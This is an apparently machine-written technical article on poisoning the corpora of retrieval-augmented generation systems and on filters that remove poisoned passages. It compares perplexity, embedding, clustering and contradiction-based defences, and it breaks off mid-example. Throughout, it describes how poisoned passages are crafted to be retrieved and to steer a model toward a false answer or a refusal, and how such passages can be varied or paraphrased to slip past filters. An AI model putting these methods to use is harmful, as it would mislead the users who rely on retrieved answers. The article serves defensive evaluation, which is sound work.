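# Filtering Poisoned Passages Before a RAG System Answers or Judges, and What Removal Does to Later Scores

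## Retrieval, poisoned passages and the place of a removal filter

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the user's question, and a large language model then answers with those passages in its prompt. The collection can be Wikipedia, a company's internal files or a crawl of the web. Developers adopted RAG because a model's own knowledge stops at the date of its training data and has gaps in specialised fields, and because models sometimes generate fluent falsehoods. Bing Search, Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity all use it.

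RAG also makes the output depend on text that somebody else wrote. Anyone who can edit the collection, or publish a page that a crawler will pick up, can plant a passage meant to change what the model produces. Security researchers call this corpus poisoning. One defence is a removal filter, which sits between the search and the model and keeps or drops each passage the search fetched.

### From corpus to reader

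The corpus is the whole stock of passages that the system can search. An encoder, which is a neural network, converts every passage into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts on similar matters get similar lists. When a query Q arrives, the same encoder or a companion to it converts the query too. The retriever then computes a score for each passage T,

S(Q, T) = Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(T)),

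where f_Q and f_T are the two encoders and Sim is a measure of closeness, such as the dot product of the two lists. It returns the k passages with the highest scores. These top-k passages are the candidate set, and k is usually tiny next to the corpus: five passages out of several million is a common experimental setting.

The last component is the reading model. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on RAG and defences against them, writes this model's step as y = F(q, R(q, D), P), where q is the query, R(q, D) is the set of passages retrieved from the corpus D, P is the instruction prompt and y is the output. Neither formula has a term for truth. The retriever selects passages for their closeness to the query, and a typical prompt tells the model to base its response on whatever context it receives.

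The formula covers two jobs, and the difference between them matters a lot once passages are removed. In the more familiar job, the model answers a question q with a reply y. In the other, it judges a claim q, such as "the bridge opened in 1932", and y is a verdict: supported, refuted, or not enough evidence. Automated fact-checkers work this way. A model in this role is an evidence judge. It differs from an answer grader, which is the string match, model or person that marks a system's outputs right or wrong in an experiment. An attacker who wants a false answer has to make the reader output one particular string. Against an evidence judge, it can be enough to push the verdict from "supported" to "not enough evidence", without making the model state any specific falsehood.

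### What a poisoned passage has to do

Most work on filters tests them against PoisonedRAG (Zou, Geng and colleagues, USENIX Security Symposium 2025) or something built on it. The attacker picks a target question and a target answer, such as "Who runs OpenAI?" and "Tim Cook", the paper's running example. The attacker can add a few passages to the corpus but cannot read it or query the reading model. The attacker knows the retriever's parameters in the "white-box" setting and has no access to the retriever in the harder "black-box" setting. Adding a few passages is fairly easy if the corpus is Wikipedia, since *PoisonedRAG* cites an earlier, conservative estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents.

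A planted passage must score high enough against the target question to enter the top k (the retrieval condition), and must then lead the reader to give the target answer (the generation condition). Zou and colleagues count the generation condition as met if the reader gives the target answer when the planted passage is its only context. The two conditions can conflict, because a passage that only repeats the question will rank near the top without changing the answer, and a persuasive false paragraph may rank too low to be retrieved.

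The attackers build each passage from two parts. The first part is meant to persuade. They ask GPT-4 to write a text of about 30 words that supports the target answer, check that a model reading it gives that answer, and try again if it doesn't. This took between one and three attempts on average. The second part is placed in front of the first and is meant to raise the passage in the retriever's ranking. In the black-box version, it is the target question itself. The white-box version tunes this opening using the retriever's parameters, which takes about 26 seconds per passage.

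They tested the attack on three question-answering datasets, Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO, whose corpora hold between 2.7 and 8.8 million passages. For each dataset they chose 100 questions with short factual answers and planted five passages per question, with k also set to five. Their main measure was the attack success rate (ASR), the share of targeted questions on which the system gives the attacker's answer. With Google's PaLM 2 as the reader, the black-box attack reached an ASR of 97% on Natural Questions, 99% on HotpotQA and 91% on MS-MARCO. Across eight reading models, three datasets and both settings, 43 of the 48 success rates are at least 90% and the lowest is 74%, so the often-quoted "over 90%" is nearly right.

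The comparison attacks show why both conditions matter. These are the results on Natural Questions with PaLM 2:

| What the attacker plants | Poisoned share of the top five | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| The target question and nothing else | 100% | 3% |
| Random characters tuned to the retriever | 99% | 1% |
| A string optimised against a language model only | 0% | 2% |
| An instruction to output the target answer | 73% | 62% |
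| The false text without its retrieval part | 48% | 69% |
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 96% | 97% |

In the first two rows, planted passages fill the candidate set but have almost no effect, so counting them is a poor guide to harm. In the fifth row, planted passages took fewer than half of the five places on average, yet the attack worked on 69% of questions. That average may hide a split between questions where all five planted passages surfaced and questions where none did, so it does not prove that a couple of poisoned passages are enough. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that a filter that removes half the poisoned passages will halve the damage.

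In the last row, a poisoned share of 96% means that an average of 4.8 of the five passages the reader received came from the attacker. On HotpotQA the share was 100%, so a filter that removed every poisoned passage would leave the reader with an empty context. The planted passages had pushed the genuine ones out of the top five, and the system would have to retrieve more passages at the start or search again to recover them.

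Later attacks need fewer passages. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) presents CorruptRAG, which limits the attacker to one poisoned text per query because a single text is easier to plant and harder to notice. Chang, Li and colleagues also poison a single document in *One Shot Dominance*, targeting complex questions as well as simple ones. Tran and colleagues instead describe attacks that optimise a small set of texts to serve many queries at once.

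Some attacks plant a passage that leads the model to refuse a question it would otherwise have answered correctly, rather than to give a false answer. An experimenter who counts only the attacker's chosen false answer as a success will record these attacks as failures even when they work, so the definition of success has to match the attacker's aim.

### Where a removal filter sits

Tran and colleagues sort defences by the stage at which they act. At intake, an operator can sanitise the corpus or favour sources with established authority. After retrieval, a re-ranker can push suspect candidates down the list, which in effect removes any that fall below the final cut-off. A removal filter acts at about the same point but explicitly decides whether to keep or drop each candidate. Later, a system can keep the poisoned passages but limit their influence by generating a separate answer from each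 passage and aggregating the answers, so that a few bad passages cannot determine the result. After a bad output is discovered, an operator can use traceback methods to look for the passages that caused it.

*Recommandations de sécurité pour un système d'IA générative à enrichissement contextuel (RAG)*, a guide from France's national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, covers the risks in how a RAG system accesses, selects and uses external sources. ANSSI warns that attackers already use some of the published attacks on such systems.

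A removal filter has one advantage over intake checks because it runs after retrieval and can use the query. A passage that looks harmless in a corpus of millions can look odd beside the nine others retrieved for the same question. However, the filter has only those ten passages to compare and must run while the user waits. The passages it doesn't remove, good or bad, form the remaining context, which is what the reading model receives.

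### Measuring a filter on ten candidates

An invented case makes the measures easier to hold apart. A user asks in what year a certain bridge opened. The correct answer is 1932 and the attacker wants 1947. The retriever returns ten candidates. Five are poisoned (P1 to P5), and each gives 1947. Five are clean (C1 to C5), but only C1 and C2 mention the opening year; the other three deal with the bridge's length, its designer and its traffic. The filter gives each passage a suspicion score between 0 and 1:

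| Passage | P1 | P2 | P3 | C1 | P4 | C2 | P5 | C3 | C4 | C5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicion score | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Opening year given | 1947 | 1947 | 1947 | 1932 | 1947 | 1932 | 1947 | none | none | none |

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) depends only on the scores. It is the probability that the filter scores a random poisoned passage as more suspect than a random clean one. Five poisoned and five clean passages make 25 poisoned-clean pairs. The filter misorders three of them (C1 scores above P4 and P5, and C2 above P5), so the AUROC is 22/25, or 0.88. Random scoring would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ordering would give 1.

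An AUROC of 0.88 does not settle which passages go. For that the operator has to choose a threshold and drop everything that scores above it. The threshold or rule in actual use, together with the errors it produces, is the operating point. The errors come in two kinds. The miss rate is the share of poisoned candidates that the filter lets through, which statisticians call the false-negative rate. The clean-removal rate is the share of benign candidates that it drops, the false-positive rate. Three thresholds on the same ten scores give:

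| Threshold | Passages dropped | Miss rate | Clean-removal rate | Remaining context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | P1, P2, P3 | 40% | 0% | 1947 twice, 1932 twice, three passages with no year |
| 0.50 | P1 to P4, C1 | 20% | 20% | 1947 once, 1932 once, three passages with no year |
| 0.33 | P1 to P5, C1, C2 | 0% | 40% | three passages with no year |

The AUROC is 0.88 in every row. A stricter threshold removes more poison, but here it never improves the balance between true and false dates, because among the clean passages, those that answer the question most directly also get the highest suspicion scores. This pattern may or may not occur in practice. For comparison, experimenters sometimes use oracle removal, which takes out exactly the poisoned passages by using the true labels. Here it would leave C1 to C5, with 1932 stated twice and no rival date.

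The tradeoff at a given threshold also depends on how many candidate passages are poisoned. Suppose the middle threshold's error rates hold in general, so that the filter removes 20% of clean passages and misses 20% of poisoned ones. Against an attack that places one poisoned passage among nine clean ones, the filter would drop 1.8 clean passages on average and have a four-in-five chance of catching the poisoned one. On an unattacked query with ten clean passages, it would drop two on average with no benefit.

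ASR is measured later in the pipeline, on the reader's outputs, so it depends on the filter, the reader and how the experimenter identifies the attacker's answer. A single query either yields 1947 or does not, so the rate must be calculated over many targeted queries. Zou and colleagues counted a success whenever the target answer appeared in the output, even if the reply mentioned it only to reject it. They found that checking outputs by hand on Natural Questions gave similar results, although it lowered the black-box figure for GPT-4 from 97% to 92%, and the largest gap between the two methods was eight points. Gaps of that size hardly matter when an attack nearly always works, but they matter more when ranking two filters that both leave an ASR of a few per cent.

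### Three different achievements

The bridge example shows that detecting poison, producing a sound remaining context and obtaining a trustworthy score are separate things. At the strictest threshold, the filter detects all the poison, but the remaining context is bad because no passage in it gives the year. The reader may then refuse, guess wrongly, or produce 1932 from what it learned in training. None of these is the attacker's answer, so the query adds nothing to the ASR. In the third case, the answer would also raise an accuracy score, even though the retrieved evidence contributed nothing to it.

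The loss is easier to see with an evidence judge. For the claim that the bridge opened in 1932, the right verdict is "supported" when the judge receives the five clean passages. It becomes "not enough evidence" when the judge receives only the three that survive the strictest threshold, even though none of them is poisoned. Poisoned passages can also get through without changing the answer. Two do so at the loosest threshold, and a reader model may still answer 1932 from memory.

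Filtering out poisoned passages does not correct the errors a RAG system makes without an attack. Before any attack, the system that Zou and colleagues tested answered 70% of its target questions correctly on Natural Questions, 80% on HotpotQA and 83% on MS-MARCO. A defence could reduce the ASR on Natural Questions to zero and restore every passage displaced by the poison, and the system would still get three in ten of those questions wrong.

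## Filters that score each passage on its own

The simplest removal filters score each retrieved passage for suspicion using its own text, sometimes together with the query, without considering the other passages. They measure a property that an attacker's writing might disturb, such as how predictable the words are, and compare it with the same property in text the operator believes is clean. Each filter therefore depends on a guess about how attackers write. It doesn't check whether a passage is true, and it will also drop legitimate passages that share the suspicious trait.

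### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. The model goes through the passage from left to right and gives each token (a word or part of a word) a probability based on the tokens before it. For a passage R with n tokens r_1 to r_n,

PPL(R) = exp( −(1/n) Σ log p(r_i | r_1, …, r_{i−1}) ).

If a model gives the three tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02, their product is 0.001, and the perplexity is the cube root of 1/0.001, which is 10. That is about as much uncertainty as a choice between ten equally likely tokens at every step. Replacing the last token with a random one whose probability is 0.00002 lowers the product to one in a million and raises the perplexity to 100. In a passage of 100 tokens, the same replacement at the end would raise the perplexity by only about 7%, so a long stretch of ordinary prose can hide a few strange tokens.

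These filters usually set the threshold at a high percentile of the scores for clean text. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) scores clean passages with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and drops every candidate that scores above the 99th percentile. This should remove about 1% of clean passages if the clean sample resembles what the retriever will return later.

The filter relies on poison reading like gibberish, as it did in some early attacks. *Machine Against the RAG* (Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov, 2024) describes "blocker" documents, which provoke refusals. The optimised version begins as the question followed by 50 exclamation marks. For up to 1,000 steps, the attacker picks one of the 50 positions, tries 32 random replacement tokens there, and keeps the version that brings the system's reply closest to a chosen refusal. The search doesn't select for readable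 text, and the blockers had an average perplexity of 290.64, against 15.93 for clean passages. With a gap that large, even a crude threshold should catch most of them.

Poison written by a language model is a different matter. A model generates text by choosing tokens that it considers likely, and another model trained on similar data will tend to find them likely too. A false date doesn't change this much, because "1947" is about as predictable as "1932" after "the bridge opened in". Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025), in *RAGPart & RAGMask*, took irrelevant documents, altered them in several ways so that a retriever would return them, and measured the results with GPT-2. On Natural Questions, they found:

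| Document | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 143 |
| With the target question added | 119 |
| Paraphrased by a model trained to get documents retrieved | 74 |
| With tokens tuned to the retriever in one place | 113 to 5,726, depending on the retriever |
| With tuned tokens spread through the text | 392 to 12,021, depending on the retriever |

An upper threshold that caught the second and third kinds would also remove typical clean documents. Even the tuned tokens scored below clean text for one of the four retrievers. In one set of tests in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), a perplexity filter lowered the success rate of black-box PoisonedRAG only from 65% to 60%.

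An operator could also drop passages with unusually low perplexity, but that would remove well-edited encyclopedia prose and standard legal wording too. The operator cannot reuse a threshold from another experiment, because perplexity depends on the scoring model and the corpus as well as on the passage. Clean text averaged 143 in one of these studies and about 16 in the other.

The filter can remove harmless passages, most obviously tables. A list of bridges with their spans and opening years has little grammar to help the model predict the text, and every number is hard to predict, so the passage may exceed the threshold even though it contains the year the user wants. Text in a dialect that is rare in the model's training data has the same problem.

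### RAGuard

In *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks*, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) tried to repair the perplexity filter with RAGuard (two unrelated projects share the name). RAGuard first retrieves N = 3k passages instead of k. If k is five, an attacker who planted five passages can fill at most a third of the fifteen candidates, and clean passages that the planted ones displaced can be retrieved again.

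RAGuard then cuts each candidate into two parts, R_pre and R_post, and computes f for each, where f is the logarithm of perplexity (the formula above without the exponential). Two scores come from these values:

PD(R) = f(R_pre) − f(R_post)

PM(R) = max( f(R_pre), f(R_post) )

The perplexity difference, PD, should expose passages that join two kinds of writing, such as those white-box PoisonedRAG produces. Suppose the tuned opening has f = 7 and the false paragraph after it, equally long, has f = 3. The whole passage then has f = 5, or a perplexity of about 148, which is close to what Pathmanathan and colleagues measured for clean text, but the difference of 4 between the halves would stand out. The maximum, PM, covers passages whose halves are both badly written and differ little in perplexity.

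The last score, TS(R), is the similarity between the query and passage embeddings. It is meant to catch poisoned passages that repeat the question in order to be retrieved. Perplexity cannot detect this repetition because a question is ordinary language.

Cheng and colleagues set the cut-offs using 1,000 random texts from the corpus. They remove a candidate if its PD falls in the top or bottom 2.5% of that sample, or if its PM or TS falls in the top 2.5%. These ranges add up to 10%, so the rule could remove up to one in ten clean passages. If more than k candidates remain, the reader gets the k most relevant. If none remain, the system retrieves a larger set.

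Nobody has to check that the 1,000 texts are clean if poison is rare. With 500 planted passages among the 2.7 million texts of Natural Questions, a random sample of that size contains 0.2 poisoned texts on average. A sample from a small company wiki might contain enough poison to need checking.

The published algorithm implies that the similarity cut-off comes from comparing the query with random texts. Such a cut-off would remove practically every candidate, because the top 2.5% of Natural Questions is about 67,000 texts and the candidates are the fifteen most similar to the query. The reported removal rates are far lower, so the experiments must have based the cut-off on something else. In their re-implementation, Kumar and Sahaym avoid the problem by calibrating on clean passages that the retriever returned for other questions.

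Cheng and colleagues tested RAGuard on 100 questions per dataset, with five planted passages per question and GPT-3.5 as the reader. They compared it with perplexity over the whole passage and with a version that computes perplexity in windows. Under PoisonedRAG, they reported:

| Dataset | Filter | Miss rate | Clean-removal rate | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Perplexity | 40.7% | 69.7% | 65.9% |
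| | Windowed perplexity | 29.2% | 20.4% | 80.7% |
| | RAGuard | 3.8% | 2.8% | 99.9% |
| MS-MARCO | Perplexity | 41.6% | 39.6% | 66.8% |
| | Windowed perplexity | 28.5% | 19.7% | 81.9% |
| | RAGuard | 7.6% | 3.9% | 97.3% |
| HotpotQA | Perplexity | 58.7% | 70.4% | 51.5% |
| | Windowed perplexity | 27.4% | 19.3% | 82.3% |
| | RAGuard | 5.9% | 9.9% | 98.8% |

Across four attacks and five datasets, RAGuard reportedly misses at most 8.5% of poisoned passages and removes at most 9.9% of clean ones. When Kumar and Sahaym ran their own version on PoisonedRAG's Natural Questions passages, it missed 19% of the poisoned ones.

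The baseline figures look odd. On Natural Questions, the plain perplexity filter removed a larger share of clean passages than of poisoned ones, which is at least consistent with the poison being more fluent. But the same filter removed only 19.7% of clean passages when there was no attack. Adding poison shouldn't raise that rate if the filter scores each passage separately against a fixed threshold, although a different mix of clean candidates could change it somewhat.

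The accuracy column also needs care. Cheng and colleagues report 100% correct answers on Natural Questions without an attack, while Zou and colleagues' system got 70% on what should be the same 100 questions. A removal filter can hardly explain that gap, so the reader model or the way answers were marked must account for much of it.

Cheng and colleagues also tested RAGuard with parts removed. On MS-MARCO, the two perplexity tests alone missed 35.0% of the poison and the similarity test alone missed 79.8%, while the full filter missed 7.6%. This supports the idea that the tests catch different passages. Other results do not fit the stated rule that a passage is removed if any test is positive. Under that rule, adding a test cannot reduce the number of passages removed if the candidates and cut-offs stay the same. Yet on Natural Questions, for example, the version using only PD and similarity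 discarded 40.0% of clean passages, while the full filter, which adds PM, discarded 2.8%.

The paper's theoretical guarantee is weaker than it appears. If ρ is the poisoned share of the corpus and β is the share of poison that passes all the tests, the theorem gives

accuracy ≥ 1 − exp(−ck), with c = (1/3)(1/2 − ρβ)² ρβ.

For k = 5, the right-hand side never rises above about 3%. The proof's last step seems to multiply by ρβ where it should divide, and fixing that would give a larger number. A more serious problem is that the proof treats retrieval as a random draw from the corpus. On Natural Questions, a random draw of fifteen texts would contain about 0.003 poisoned ones on average, but PoisonedRAG gets nearly all of its five planted passages retrieved.

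Cheng and colleagues tested two attacks meant to evade the filter. In one, GPT-4 paraphrased the poisoned passages, and in the other, people rewrote them by hand. On the three main datasets, the filter missed at most 6.7% of the paraphrases and 2.3% of the handwritten passages. These rates are encouraging, but neither attack, as described, revised its passages until their scores passed the filter, which an attacker who knew the rule would presumably do.

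The similarity test would drop benign passages such as a help page that opens with "How do I reset my router?" and then answers the question. How often this matters depends on the corpus. *CamoDocs* (2026), which presents an attack using camouflaged documents, also tests a simpler filter that removes passages containing the query or a close variant. Without any attack, this filter had a negligible effect on accuracy on Natural Questions and HotpotQA but lowered it by about 2.5 to 3.3 percentage points on MS-MARCO. The paper's explanation is that people phrase the same question in many ways, so a clean passage seldom repeats a user's exact words. Customer-support pages may well be an exception, because their headings often use customers' wording.

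### DRS and displacement in embedding space

Other filters need no language model to score fluency. They work directly on the embeddings that the retriever has already computed.

Xian, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains*, explain why embeddings might give poison away. They studied attacks that attach arbitrary text p to a question q, mostly in medical collections. When the embeddings of p and q are nearly perpendicular, attaching p moves the embedding away from f(q) in a direction v that is roughly perpendicular to f(q). In the ideal case,

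f(q) · f(q + p) = f(q) · (f(q) + v) = f(q) · f(q).

The poisoned passage therefore stays as similar to the question, by this measure, as the question is to itself, while genuine passages on the subject are often much less similar. The poisoned passage's embedding lies in a part of the space with few clean passages, but its length is normal, so a filter that checks only length, as some early proposals did, cannot distinguish it from a clean passage's embedding.

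Plain distance from the average clean passage also works badly, because clean embeddings spread much further in some directions than in others. If clean passages have a standard deviation of 2 along one direction and 0.1 along another, a displacement of 1 is an unremarkable half a standard deviation along the first but ten standard deviations along the second, even though the plain distance is the same. Xian and colleagues used a distance that accounts for this uneven spread, fitted it to clean documents, and reported near-perfect detection of their own attacks and of earlier ones such as PoisonedRAG.

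DRS, which Kumar and Sahaym describe and re-implement, scores a passage by how far its embedding lies along the directions in which clean text varies least. To find these directions, the operator embeds a set of clean documents, computes the covariance matrix of the embeddings, and takes the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues. The threshold is the 99th percentile of the clean documents' scores. The assumption is that poison shifts an embedding in ways that ordinary writing rarely does.

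Estimating these directions takes a lot of clean text. With n calibration documents, the estimated variance can be positive along at most n − 1 directions. In an earlier draft, Kumar and Sahaym calibrated DRS on 199 documents, using an encoder whose embeddings have 384 dimensions, so at least 186 directions had an estimated variance of zero. Any new passage differs from the calibration documents along at least some of those directions, which made clean text look highly abnormal. The filter removed 98.5% of clean candidates on Natural Questions and 94.5% on a medical corpus. It also missed almost no poison, because it removed nearly everything.

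For the corrected version, Kumar and Sahaym took the top 50 clean candidates for each of 20 calibration questions. They used half to find the directions, which gave them more documents than dimensions, and the other half to set the threshold. They also fixed a mismatch between the directions used to set the threshold and those in the deployed filter. The clean-removal rate fell to 15.4% on Natural Questions and 3.5% on the medical corpus. It averaged about 10% across their four corpora, still well above the 1% expected from a 99th-percentile threshold.

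Calibration on separate halves matters because the filter selects directions for their low variance in one sample, and new clean documents will usually vary more along them. The published DRS procedure sets the threshold on the same documents that supplied the directions, so its nominal 1% is optimistic.

DRS is attractive because it is fast. Kumar and Sahaym measured about 0.4 milliseconds per query on a desktop processor, compared with roughly half a second for either perplexity or RAGuard. It also needs no query, so an operator can screen the corpus in advance. But the operator must have many clean documents of the same kind that the system will serve. If those documents are all in standard English, a passage in Scots may look displaced because the sample contained nothing like it.

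### Masked tokens and exact copies

*Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP* (2025) argues against detectors that use embeddings alone. Relevant clean passages can also lie close to the query, so a filter that treats closeness as suspicious may discard the best evidence along with the poison. GMTP (gradient-based masked token probability) instead uses the retriever's gradients to find the tokens that contribute most to a passage's similarity to the query. It hides those tokens, and a masked language model, which predicts missing words from the text on both sides, estimates how probable the original tokens were. GMTP marks the passage as poisoned if the probabilities are abnormally low.

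GMTP relies on the attacker having inserted unnatural tokens to get the passage retrieved. It is therefore better suited to catching the tuned strings of white-box attacks than a well-formed question placed at the start of a paragraph, where the surrounding words may make the masked words easy to predict. The operator also needs clean passages to establish what counts as an abnormally low probability. A legitimate page about a spare part numbered XJ-4471-B would be at risk of removal. If a user searches for that number, it is probably what makes the page similar to the query, and no model can predict it from context.

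Pathmanathan and colleagues use a related idea in RAGMask, which masks short stretches of a retrieved document and measures how far its similarity to the query drops. They remove the influential stretches and rank the documents again, so the rest of a document can still be used. They note that this approach cannot detect poison such as the sentence "The capital of France is Berlin", planted to answer the question "What is the capital of France?". The sentence is fluent and relevant, and it contains no special tokens whose removal would reveal the attack.

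Exact-duplicate removal needs the least computation of these checks. The operator computes a hash, a short code that is the same for identical texts, for each passage and deletes entries whose hashes match. The check compares passages with each other only to find exact copies. It requires no clean sample, but it assumes that the attacker planted the same text several times. PoisonedRAG has a model write each passage afresh, and changing a single character changes the hash. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, the reader answered 13.2% of the Natural Questions targets correctly with duplicate removal, compared with 0% without a defence and 99.9% with RAGuard.

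A filter that removes duplicates can also remove harmless text, such as a news agency report that several papers printed word for word. If the filter keeps one copy, the reader still has all the information about the event but can't see that several outlets ran the story. If it deletes every copy, the reader loses the report itself.

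## Filters that compare the retrieved passages with one another

A fluent false passage that answers the user's question can pass every test in the previous section, but it may still stand out from the other retrieved passages. Filters that compare passages look for either clustering or contradiction. Clustering filters need several poisoned passages to work, because they assume that passages planted to support the same false answer will resemble one another more than genuine passages do. Contradiction filters assume that most of the retrieved passages are genuine, so they can drop any that disagree with the majority. For example, if most passages say a bridge opened in 1932, the filter can drop one that says 1947.

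### TrustRAG

The first stage of *TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses k-means clustering to split the candidate passages' embeddings into two groups, and treats the denser group as suspect. PoisonedRAG's texts for one question come from the same model and prompt, so their embeddings lie close together. The k-means algorithm places two centres, assigns each passage to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its passages, and repeats until the groups stop changing.

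K-means splits the retrieved passages into two groups even when none are poisoned. When Zhou and colleagues used clustering alone, it removed about half of the passages retrieved for unpoisoned questions. TrustRAG therefore also measures shared wording with ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. It keeps groups with too little overlap. The thresholds are 0.25 for ROUGE-L and 0.85 for the cosine similarity of the embeddings. With this check, TrustRAG removed between 12% and 33% of the passages for unpoisoned questions, depending on the dataset and the embedding model. The rate was highest on MS-MARCO, possibly because text is often copied from one web page to another.

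The second stage uses the reading model's own knowledge. The model writes a passage of under 50 words from memory, or states that it doesn't know. The system then prompts it to merge this passage with the surviving candidates, leaving out irrelevant or conflicting material and anything that reads like an instruction. Finally, the model weighs the merged text against its own passage and gives the best answer it can. Besides removing material, this stage rewrites what remains before the model answers.

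The main tests used PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO, with k set to five and up to five planted passages per question. With Llama 3.1 8B as the reader, the results on Natural Questions were as follows (correct answers first, then ASR):

| Planted passages | No defence | Stage one only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71% | 65% | 82% |
| 1 | 26% / 73% | 43% / 50% | 82% / 9% |
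| 3 | 3% / 97% | 56% / 3% | 84% / 1% |
| 4 | 2% / 98% | 51% / 19% | 85% / 1% |
| 5 | 2% / 98% | 67% / 6% | 83% / 2% |

Stage one works well against three planted passages but poorly against one. The attack success rate (ASR) jumps at four planted passages on all three datasets and with all three reading models, so the jump is unlikely to be noise.

In the top row, where there is no poison to remove, full TrustRAG beats the undefended system by 11 points. The difference probably comes from the model's memory, since the same Llama model answered 70% of these questions without retrieval. Under the heaviest attack, a smaller Llama model with one billion parameters reached only about 55%, compared with 83% here. The accuracy column therefore reflects the model's stored knowledge as well as how well the filter works.

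Planting five passages did not always produce a fully poisoned context. The main experiments left the target question off the front of the planted passages, which made them harder to retrieve. Planted passages made up 48% of the top five results on Natural Questions and 36% on MS-MARCO, but 99% on HotpotQA. Later re-runs of TrustRAG and RAGDefender counted how often removal emptied such contexts.

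An attacker can also try to avoid forming a cluster. Zhou and colleagues generated planted passages with varied prompts, so that they differed in meaning, reasoning and style. This is what stage one did to the poisoned share of the context with five passages planted:

| Dataset | Original poison, before and after | Varied poison, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 48% → 10% | 29% → 22% |
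| HotpotQA | 99% → 1% | 88% → 50% |
| MS-MARCO | 36% → 7% | 20% → 17% |

Most of the varied poison got through the filtering. It also reached the top five less often than the original poison before filtering, which lends some support to the paper's argument that attackers must trade persuasiveness against variety. With both stages on and Mistral NeMo 12B as the reader, varied poison succeeded on 8%, 18% and 7% of questions, compared with 1%, 4% and 4% for the original.

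*SeCon-RAG* (2025) applies the clustering premise to the corpus itself, excluding documents too close to a cluster's centre, so it has the same weakness.

### RAGDefender

*Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (Kim, Lee and Koo, 2025) presents RAGDefender, which estimates how many of the retrieved passages are poisoned and then removes that many. It makes no extra calls to a language model.

For questions that a single passage can answer, the estimate comes from hierarchical clustering, which begins with every passage on its own and keeps merging the closest groups, here until two remain. The filter must then decide whether the poison is the smaller or the larger group. It picks the five most important words in the set using TF-IDF, a standard weighting based on how often a word occurs in a passage and how rare it is across passages. It counts the passages that contain at least three of the five. If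 n is the number of candidates, s the size of the smaller group and t this count, the estimated number of poisoned passages is

N = s if t ≤ n/2, and N = n − s otherwise.

The reasoning is that attackers repeat key words, so if most of the set shares them, most of the set is probably poison.

Questions that require facts from several passages need a different estimate of N, because the genuine passages differ so much from one another. For these questions, the filter computes each passage's mean and median similarity to the others. N is the number of passages for which both values exceed the corresponding figures for the whole set.

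In either case, the filter then lists the N(N − 1)/2 most similar pairs of passages, or a single pair if N is below two. It scores each passage by summing the squared similarities of the listed pairs that include it, then removes the N passages with the highest scores. Suppose the ten bridge candidates from the first section split into two groups of five. N is then 5 regardless of the word count, and the filter lists ten pairs. The five poisoned passages form exactly ten pairs. If those are the ten most similar pairs, each poisoned passage appears in four of them and no clean passage appears in any, so the filter removes only P1 to P5.

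The same rule removes clean passages when a query has not been attacked, because each group contains at least one passage and N is therefore never zero. If ten clean passages split into groups of six and four, the filter removes four passages when few of the ten share the key words and six when most do. Ten passages about the same bridge could easily share three words out of five.

Kim and colleagues tested RAGDefender against three attacks: PoisonedRAG, an attack that introduces typing errors, and misinformation written by a language model. They used one to six times as many planted passages as benign ones, and Natural Questions had five benign passages per question. With four times as many planted passages and GPT-4o as the reader, the attack success rate (ASR) on Natural Questions was 3% for all three attacks, and accuracy was between 73% and 75%. Under the same conditions, RobustRAG,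 which answers from each passage separately and aggregates the answers, left an ASR of 54% to 84%. On MS-MARCO under PoisonedRAG, RAGDefender's ASR rose from 2% at the lowest ratio of planted to benign passages to 8% at the highest, while accuracy fell from 90% to 82%.

These figures assume that the search always returns at least one benign passage, which rules out one of the hardest cases. The paper also sets k to five for Natural Questions, but five results cannot include thirty planted passages and a benign one, so the filter presumably received a larger pool.

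The results also vary a good deal with the surrounding system. At the highest ratio, with LLaMA-7B as the reader, RAGDefender cut the ASR on Natural Questions from 73% to 5% inside SELF-RAG, a system in which the model also assesses what it retrieves. Inside BlendedRAG, which combines several kinds of search, the ASR fell only from 89% to 62% on Natural Questions and from 87% to 78% on MS-MARCO. In the ordinary pipeline, attackers who made their passages less similar did only slightly better than usual. On MS-MARCO, with twice as many poisoned passages as benign ones, their ASR was 15% with the filter and 97% without it. When attackers replaced words with synonyms instead, the ASR with the filter was 12%.

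### ReliabilityRAG and the contradiction graph

In *ReliabilityRAG*, Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025) object that attackers will naturally write poison to resemble benign text, so it may not form a separate cluster. They look for contradictions between passages instead. Their main setting is web search, where reaching first place is much harder for an attacker than reaching tenth, so they treat a higher rank as evidence that a passage is reliable.

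ReliabilityRAG first has the reading model answer the question from each passage alone, and discards passages that produce "I don't know". A natural language inference (NLI) model, which classifies one statement as following from another, contradicting it or neither, then compares every pair of answers. The filter builds a contradiction graph by drawing an edge between two passages if the NLI model puts the probability that their answers contradict each other at 0.5 or more. It then finds the largest set of passages with no edges between them, known as a maximum independent set, and the reading model answers from that set. If several sets tie for largest, the filter compares their passages' ranks in order and takes the set with the higher-ranked passages.

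Finding the largest set takes exponential time in general, but twenty passages have only about a million subsets, which a computer can check in milliseconds. Generating the separate answers takes longer. With ten passages and Mistral-7B on a data-centre graphics processor, the median time per query rose from 0.17 to 0.61 seconds.

Suppose that a search about the bridge returns six passages:

| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
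|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer from this passage alone | 1932 | 1947 | 1932 | 1932 | 1947 | 1932 |
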